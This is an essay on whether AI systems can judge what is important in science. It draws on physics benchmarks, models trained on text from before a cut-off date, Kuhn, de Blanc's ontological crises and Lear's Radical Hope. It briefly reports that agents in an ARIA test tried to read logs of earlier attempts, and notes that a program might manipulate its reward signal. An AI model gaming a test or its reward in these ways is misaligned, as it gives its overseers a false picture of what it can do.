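But Skill-Mix tells the model which skills to combine, so it doesn't test whether the model can judge which ones are relevant. A newer test leaves that choice to the model. Physicists wrote 50 unpublished problems from different areas of theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert nearly a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and GLM 5.3 solved 21, according to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), from the Russian outlet iXBT. The physicists at first marked several of Astra's correct answers as wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions.

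To solve such a problem, a model has to work out which of the many methods in physics are relevant. But the problems tested known methods and had checkable answers. The same article adds that models are still worse at choosing an important problem and at recognising when to change direction.

People also chose the question in a case of original research from early 2026. The physicist Andrew Strominger and his colleagues had got stuck on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and that an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger had deliberately picked a problem that physicists understood well enough to state clearly. Although the answer was new, physicists had already judged that it was worth finding.

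### Models that have never heard of relativity

The hardest test of the thesis would be to train a model only on text from before a great discovery and see whether it makes that discovery. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model trained on English text from before 1931 and suggest testing such models on later inventions, like the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI systems by whether they can rediscover known breakthroughs.

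Nobody has published a sound result yet. The existing models are small, and text from after the cut-off date tends to get into their training data. The table compares three of these models with a small modern one. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The scores come from *A Language Model from 1913* by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who built TypewriterLM.

| Model | Text should end in | Parameters | Easy school science questions answered correctly |
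|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Guessing would give about 25 per cent. Some of the questions are unfair to a model from 1913 because they use words or facts from later decades. Even so, a model that misses more than half of them would probably not find general relativity, and we would learn very little about recombination from its failure. Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie could learn to program from a few examples. All its correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, it produced the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus.

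Talkie and TypewriterLM also lack much of what Einstein read, because they were trained mainly on English text and many of the important physics papers of the time were in German.

Text from after a model's cutoff date easily gets into its training data. An old book may have a modern introduction or the wrong date in a library catalogue, and some programs that transcribe scanned pages add modern facts. An earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one contains some information about the United Nations. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900. Its developer also trained a version on physics texts from before 1905, as *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* explains, and built the physics reasoning models on that version. The extra years make a large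 difference because Henri Poincaré was already lecturing on a "principle of relativity" in 1904.

Luo and colleagues took more precautions. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from their texts. When they taught the model to answer questions, they accepted only answers whose words all came from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They still say it is hard to remove every trace of later text.

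To check a cut-off, researchers measure how much a description of an event surprises the model:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes

Talkie and TypewriterLM both show more surprise at events after their cut-off dates than at earlier ones, but this is weak evidence that their training text contains nothing later. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, reports that surprise at events after 1840 also rose in models whose training text did not end there, including one trained on the history used for the test. An average over thousands of events could also fail to reveal a single page about relativity, which might be enough to give the model the idea.

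A better model with cleaner text would still need careful questions. "What follows if light has the same speed for every observer?" gives away the premise that made Einstein's theory possible. An open question, such as what is wrong with current physics, avoids this but invites a great many answers. Suppose a model hits on the right premise by luck in one answer out of 1,000. The chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 answers is

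1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Researchers who already know about special relativity could pick out that answer and call it a discovery, but they would be judging its importance themselves, with a century of hindsight. A fairer test would make the model rank its own answers before anyone reads them. The test would also need a human comparison, since nearly every physicist alive in 1905 missed special relativity too.

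Some researchers try to avoid the problem of leaked text. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns famous discoveries into puzzles without their field's technical terms. A modern model might still recognise the discoveries, and whoever writes the puzzle has already picked out the relevant facts. Zhang (2026) tests models on invented physics in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, has agents look for the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead.

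### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, object that the parts themselves are not fixed. In one of their examples, a robot has to open a coconut with only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. The block's sharp corners would crack the shell, but no rule leads from "paperweight" to "coconut opener". Nobody could list every use of an engine block, because its uses depend on what else is around and what someone is trying to do. They conclude that an algorithm, confined to a small world, can't find truly new uses, whereas organisms find them all the time.

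If they are right, the recombination thesis fails because a system can't combine parts that are missing from its descriptions. This is a serious problem for a robot whose programmer has entered "paperweight" as the only fact about engine blocks. A language model has much richer descriptions. They include the facts that engine blocks are heavy, hard and angular and that coconuts crack when they hit something sharp. The model can work out from these facts that an engine block could crack a coconut, without needing a list of uses.

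Language models are quite good at finding new uses for familiar objects. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, though the best human ideas were as good or better. People have written about unusual uses of candles, so this test has precedent. Roli and colleagues could also say that some property of the engine block that nobody has ever described will one day matter. In that case, a person who can pick up the block and try things would have an advantage over a model that only reads, but so would a robot with a camera and an arm.

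Roli and colleagues think an organism has goals because it keeps itself alive, and stakes enter their argument only through those goals. But they say the robot fails because nobody can list all uses in advance, which would be just as true if the robot could starve. The robot also has a goal, since someone has asked it to open the coconut.

### The leap to new premises

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't produce the new premises on which a theory such as general relativity rests. He grants that models are good at induction, which finds general patterns across many cases, and are getting good at deduction, which works out what follows from given premises. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but that it lacks abduction, the invention of an explanation for something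 puzzling.

Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have led to Einstein's assumptions. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit, and Newton's theory of gravity fitted the data almost perfectly. Its one known failure was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. Deduction can't produce premises, because it starts from them. Einstein instead imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity on the way down, and inferred that gravity and acceleration are fundamentally the same. A language model has never felt itself fall, so Zahavy considers it "structurally incapable" of this step.

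The paper reports no experiment, and its account of discovery rests largely on one physicist's description of his own thinking. The claim that the step requires physical sensation is also doubtful. Physicists had known since Galileo that all objects fall at the same rate, and Newton's laws imply that anything a falling man lets go of will float beside him. A system could get that far by combining descriptions that were already widely published.

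Einstein saw that a known fact mattered more than other physicists had thought. They had measured the agreement between two kinds of mass, the resistance to being pushed and the response to gravity, to about one part in a billion, and carried on with Newton's theory. Einstein treated the agreement as a clue to what gravity is. He and Hendrik Lorentz had earlier given different weight to the same facts when the experiment by Michelson and Morley failed to detect the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, whereas Einstein offered a different theory altogether.

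Relativity is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that inherited judgments of the parts are enough, because the inherited judgment was that this fact needed no explanation. It is a weaker counterexample to the idea that combining descriptions and then applying a standard is enough. Einstein disliked having one kind of theory for particles and another for fields, and physicists had admired unifying theories since Newton. A model could have inherited this preference for unification from them, although it would also have inherited their confidence in Newton's physics.

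Gangloff sides with Zahavy and points out that the mathematical results AI systems produced in 2026 stayed within a largely fixed set of concepts and pursued goals people had already stated. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran claimed to go further when he published a new approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that one physicist pointed to problems the AI had introduced and that another critic called the paper a publicity stunt. Even if the theory holds up, it will be hard to tell whether Chandrasekaran or the AI supplied its premises.

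Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a program that simulates how physical things behave and lets an AI system intervene in the simulation, for instance by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift. Such a program would have no more to lose than a language model does. He comes closer to the stakes argument when he suggests that a machine may also need strong convictions, like Kepler's belief in the central place of the Sun. But he treats these convictions as starting assumptions for the machine to test, and a programmer could supply them.

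His own example also fits badly with the idea that stakes reveal what is relevant. A man falling off a roof has his life at stake, so the ground is what matters to him, but Einstein's insight came from ignoring the ground.

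## When the standard of importance itself changes

Physicists could judge Einstein's new premises by a standard they already had, but for a child who grows up on Mars, we would have to question the standard of health itself. Such a change of standard is hard to stage in a laboratory, so most of the evidence comes from history.

### "After this nothing happened"

In the late 1920s Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman. He had grown up among buffalo hunters and warriors before the US government confined the Crow to a reservation in the 1880s. He would not talk about the years that followed. When the buffalo went away, he said, the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened". In *Radical Hope*, Lear (2006) asks what that last remark could mean if it were true.

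Much still seems to have happened. The Point's *on preservation*, an editors' letter about the book, mentions that Plenty Coups married, moved to the reservation and testified before Congress several times. But the system that made acts count as achievements had gone. Taylor (2007) describes this system in *A Different Kind of Courage*, a review for The New York Review of Books. A Crow warrior could "count coups" by planting a stick in the ground in front of an enemy, and he then had to hold that line or die. The Crow moved around to hunt, so the boundary of their territory moved too, and the stick forced their rivals to recognise where it ran. Stealing a horse tied up in an enemy camp also counted. Parents named girls as well as boys after famous exploits, and people prayed mostly for success in war.

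Tribal warfare was illegal on the reservation, so the police would treat a young Crow man who took a horse from a neighbouring tribe as a thief, and if he pushed a stick into the ground, it marked nothing. Lear compares two people who want a buffalo burger. One hears from the waiter that the last buffalo is dead. The other lives in a world without restaurants, where nothing anyone says could count as an order. Crow warriors had always risked failing to defend the stick, but now, like the second person, they could not even try.

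This is awkward for the view that stakes make things relevant. The Crow could lose their land, their children's future and their existence as a people. Food and territory still mattered to them, as Weber and Varela would expect. But according to The Point, they were losing the ability to act in ways that meant anything beyond survival. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that being a Crow warrior was an identity, and so was itself a stake. If so, the Crow still had that stake but could no longer act on it.

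The evidence for Lear's reading is thin. In the longer version of the remark that The Museum of Dreams quotes, Plenty Coups adds that Linderman knows "that part of my life as well as I do". He may have seen no need to describe it, or found it too painful. In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, an interview, Lear says he doesn't claim to know what Plenty Coups really meant. But Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, made a similar remark to Linderman about raising children on the reservation: "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand."

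### Impossible or unintelligible?

Hubert Dreyfus, who had described the regress in deciding what is relevant, thought that Lear had confused two kinds of loss. In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (2009), written with Sean Kelly, Dreyfus compares someone whose beloved has died with someone who has fallen out of love. The bereaved person longs for the past, while the other can no longer understand the attraction. Both of Lear's diners are like the bereaved person, since they can still miss buffalo burgers. A diner would have to become a vegetarian who can't imagine why anyone would order a buffalo burger to find the old life unintelligible.

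Plenty Coups later buried his coup-stick in the grave of the unknown soldier. Dreyfus asks whether this meant that a life of heroic fighting was no longer possible, or that Plenty Coups no longer understood why anyone would fight over territory and scalp people. The hearts that fell to the ground suggest the former, because people don't grieve for a life they have stopped seeing the point of. If so, the old standard was intact and the Crow could still apply it, but it gave every act open to them a score of zero, so it couldn't help them choose.

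In *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009), Lear argues that people easily overlook a breakdown in practical intelligibility because they treat the problem as one for theoretical reason. An elder could presumably still explain to a grandchild what counting coups had been, but nobody could use the idea to decide how to spend the day or what to teach a son.

A language model can also explain what counting coups was, but it has no life to lead. Pretty Shield was troubled by a life she had to lead. Defenders of the constitutive claim can reasonably see her remark as an example of what such a model lacks, although having to lead that life wasn't enough for her to know how.

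### What the chickadee contributed

When Plenty Coups was nine, he went alone into the wilderness to seek a vision, as Crow boys did. He dreamed that a storm knocked down every tree in the forest except one, where a chickadee lived. The Crow had long regarded the chickadee as a guide to the future. They took the dream to mean that their way of life would end, but that they could survive if they listened and learned from others as the chickadee does.

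The dream gave the Crow a reason to expect that a new definition of courage or honour would emerge, and a way of behaving until then. Lear calls this radical hope because it is hope for a good that people do not yet have the concepts to understand. The Crow had inherited both the practice of seeking visions and the meaning of the chickadee from earlier generations, so when the inherited standard stopped working, Plenty Coups relied on another part of the same inheritance.

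The Crow took up farming, sided with the United States against rival tribes and sent young people to university. Delegations to Washington, some led by Plenty Coups, kept large territories under Crow control. What the Crow stood to lose gave them some guidance. Plenty Coups explained the alliance as the only course that "might save our beautiful country for us", so he knew at least one thing he wanted to keep. But the Crow could have despaired or fought a last heroic battle with the same things at stake, so the stakes alone did not determine their choice.

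Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief, considered it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. The comparison with the Crow is imperfect because the government was a possible ally for them and an enemy for the Sioux. Lear declines to choose between Sitting Bull and Plenty Coups, while Taylor thinks Plenty Coups saw the situation more realistically. To describe Plenty Coups's choice as brave, Lear has to use what he calls a thinner concept of courage, which means acting steadily and with clear sight when nobody fully knows what is good. This concept applies away from the battlefield, but it gives less guidance than the rule about the stick, and Sitting Bull's supporters could have claimed it too.

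### What chemists stopped asking

Scientists sometimes change their standards without losing a way of life. For much of the eighteenth century, one of a chemist's main tasks was to explain the qualities of substances, such as why some are acidic and others burn. Phlogiston, a supposed ingredient of everything that burns, helped with this. Chemists thought each metal was a different earth combined with phlogiston, which explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen-based chemistry had no phlogiston, so it lost this explanation. Kuhn (1962) argues in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that chemists made up for the loss by changing their standards, and that for much of the nineteenth century they did not fault a theory for failing to explain qualities.

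In his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn lists five things that scientists want from a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). Scientists share these values but can disagree about how to apply them, and the values can conflict. For example, scientists couldn't choose between the oxygen and phlogiston theories of combustion on accuracy alone. The oxygen theory explained the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which supporters of phlogiston had hardly tried to do, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals are alike.

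Some invented marks out of 10 show what chemists had to decide. Suppose oxygen gets 9 for weights and 2 for qualities, and phlogiston gets 1 and 7. A chemist who gives weights an importance of w, between 0 and 1, would rate the theories like this:

oxygen = 9w + 2(1 − w)

phlogiston = 1w + 7(1 − w)

Oxygen scores higher if w is above 5/13, or about 0.38. More careful experiments on metals could change the marks, but they couldn't determine w, the weight that reflects which successes matter more.

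*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses a more radical argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three values, so majority rule produces no winner. Okasha applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method of combining rankings can meet certain reasonable conditions and always avoid this kind of problem. Using marks instead of rankings, as in the oxygen example, avoids the theorem, but then someone has to choose w.

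This doesn't mean that every choice is equally good. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling such criteria "values" because the word suggests that scientists pick them freely. Kuhn thought that later theories are better at solving puzzles and that scientists are right to care about this, but he saw no standard higher than the agreement of the scientific community. He thought Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston for longer than was reasonable, but that his resistance never became illogical.

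Chemists on both sides of the dispute over Lavoisier's theory had reputations to lose, but that didn't help them decide how much measurements of weight should count. A language model trained only on chemistry from before Lavoisier would have learned to mark his theory down for ignoring the similarities among metals. Many chemists marked it down for the same reason, having learned the same standard from their teachers. We should expect the model and the chemists to share this mistake if the limits of an inherited standard cause it.

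Chemists returned to problems that the old standard had counted as important once quantum mechanics made it possible to explain a compound's colour and why it is solid or liquid. In the nineteenth century, a model that still ranked questions about qualities as important would have seemed out of date. It would have been wrong about what chemists could usefully work on at the time, but perhaps right that the problem mattered.

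### A corridor with one square too many

Programmers can face a version of this problem that is simple enough to analyze mathematically. Suppose they tell a program to keep a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The program then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal now refers to something missing from its ontology, or picture of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

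The programmers could avoid the crisis by having the program pursue a reward signal, because the program's inputs stay the same whatever it believes about atoms. De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory because people want the room to be warm, the signal only stands in for that, and the program might learn to manipulate the signal.

His alternative is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and look up what those were worth:

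U(new state s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(old state t)

Here U is the utility, or desirability, of a state, and φ(t | s) is the probability that s translates into the old state t. In his example, a program models its world as a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

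To find φ, de Blanc also defines a translation φ⁻¹ in the other direction, and looks for the pair that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. He minimises

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Tˣ is a table of where action x leads from each square, A is a table of the input the program receives on each square, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term, for instance, compares the result of taking a step in the new corridor with the result of translating the square into the old model, taking the step there and translating the result back.

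De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several translations, and he reports the best one from ten runs. The last column of the table shows the result of applying that translation to a different goal.

| New square | Old square it translates into | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
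| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the program goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the middle square gets about half the full score. That score reflects how the two models fit together, and nobody has considered whether standing there is half as good.

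Even the best translation is rough. A step to the right from the middle square always leads to the fourth, but when the program goes through the old model, it gives the fourth square a probability of only 36 per cent and the right end 50 per cent.

A better search wouldn't settle a deeper ambiguity about whether the goal was the right end of the corridor or the square three steps from the left end. These were the same square in the old corridor, but they are different squares in the new one. De Blanc mentions stopping one square short of the end as a less plausible reading of the goal. But if the programmers had wanted the robot three steps from a heater on the left wall, they would have written the same utility function, 0, 0, 0, 1, and would now want the fourth square. The method picks the fifth whichever they wanted, because the old model never included the reason for the goal.

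Having something to lose would not help the program here, because a program whose goal is survival can also face an ontological crisis. Such a program might model itself as one process on one computer, then learn that its operators store a backup every night and can run ten copies at once. If they delete nine of the copies, whether the program survives depends on what counts as "the program", which its old model did not need to specify. De Blanc notes that people face such crises too, and suggests finding out how they reinterpret their values.

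He describes his method as improvised and too slow for large models. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining a utility function on a model that the agent learns for itself, mainly to stop agents from deceiving themselves about their observations. More recent work offers ways to write down what a new concept would require. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents what a person cares about as a list of features, each with a number for how much the person likes it:

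G(ξ) = Σ R(ω) · λ(ξ, ω)

G is how good a course of events ξ is, λ is how strongly feature ω is present in it, and R is how much the person likes that feature. For a child on Earth, the features might include pain, growth and broken bones. "Could live on Earth one day" wouldn't be among them, because it is true of every child there. That feature is easy to add to λ for a child on Mars, but the formula has no R for it. Similarly, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the meaning of a value as a function that scores everything in a given domain. To apply "health" on Mars, someone would have to supply or learn the scores for that domain.

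### Acting for a value you don't yet grasp

People acquire new values. Someone bored by classical music may take a course because she suspects she is missing something. She can't give the reason a music lover would give, since she doesn't hear what the music lover hears. In *Aspiration*, Callard says she acts on a proleptic reason, one she knows to be a defective version of the reason she hopes to understand later.

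Callard argues that people change their values gradually, not through one big decision. In a review, Thomason gives the example of people who become parents. They imagine parenthood, move towards it in fits and starts, and spend time with other people's children. The decision is only one part of this process. On this account, a person can rationally pursue a value while still learning what it is.

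*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that the aspirants in Callard's account seem to have no desire to do what they are doing, only an intellectual respect for it. If aspiration is like this, a defender of the stakes argument might doubt that it can sustain anyone's effort. Intellectual respect would also be the part of aspiration that a machine could most easily copy. A model can treat its current measure of health as provisional, look for signs that the measure leaves something out, and avoid treatments that would close off one of the options.

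Callard's aspirants usually have help. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, she calls them "characteristically needy people", because they know their own idea of the value is insufficient and rely on teachers and coaches. The music student's teacher already has the value she is trying to acquire, and she borrows the teacher's sense of what to listen for until she develops her own, much as a young scientist does. Plenty Coups had no such teacher, because nobody knew how to live well as a Crow without buffalo or war. He could learn farming and law from others, but not what would make those activities honourable for the Crow.

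### Who can say that it counts

About a century later, Nina Sanders organised an exhibition about her people, the Crow, at the Field Museum in Chicago. It was the museum's first exhibition with a Crow curator, and she had spent a year fighting over what to show and who would decide. Seventy Crow came to Chicago to celebrate. At the end of a parade, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear, who was there, told the University of Notre Dame that Plenty Coups could never have imagined this use of the phrase.

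If asked for new meanings of an old warrior's honour, a language model might well suggest winning control of how a museum tells your people's story. But in 1890 that suggestion would have been neither right nor wrong, because no Crow yet used the phrase for that honour in that way. It became right partly because a tribal leader said it and other Crow accepted it. *The Fate of a Warrior Culture* (Sherman, 2009) observes that Lear takes up the first-person point of view of the Crow, both singular and collective. An outsider can propose a new meaning to the Crow but can't accept it for them.

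This is the strongest support the cases in this section give the stakes side, and it concerns authority more than insight. The Crow had to find a new standard because they had to go on living, whereas de Blanc's program could stand still in its corridor forever without harm. That need didn't tell the Crow what the standard should be, and they took generations to find out. Vulnerability alone doesn't give someone the authority to decide, either. A Montana settler whose farm was failing had plenty at stake, but that didn't give him the authority to tell Nina Sanders that she had counted coups.

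On Mars, a model could work out how each treatment would affect the child's bones, and even suggest an idea of health that nobody has considered. The child and her parents would still have a claim, which the model lacks, to choose between different ideas of health, because they will live with the result, though they could choose badly and regret it.
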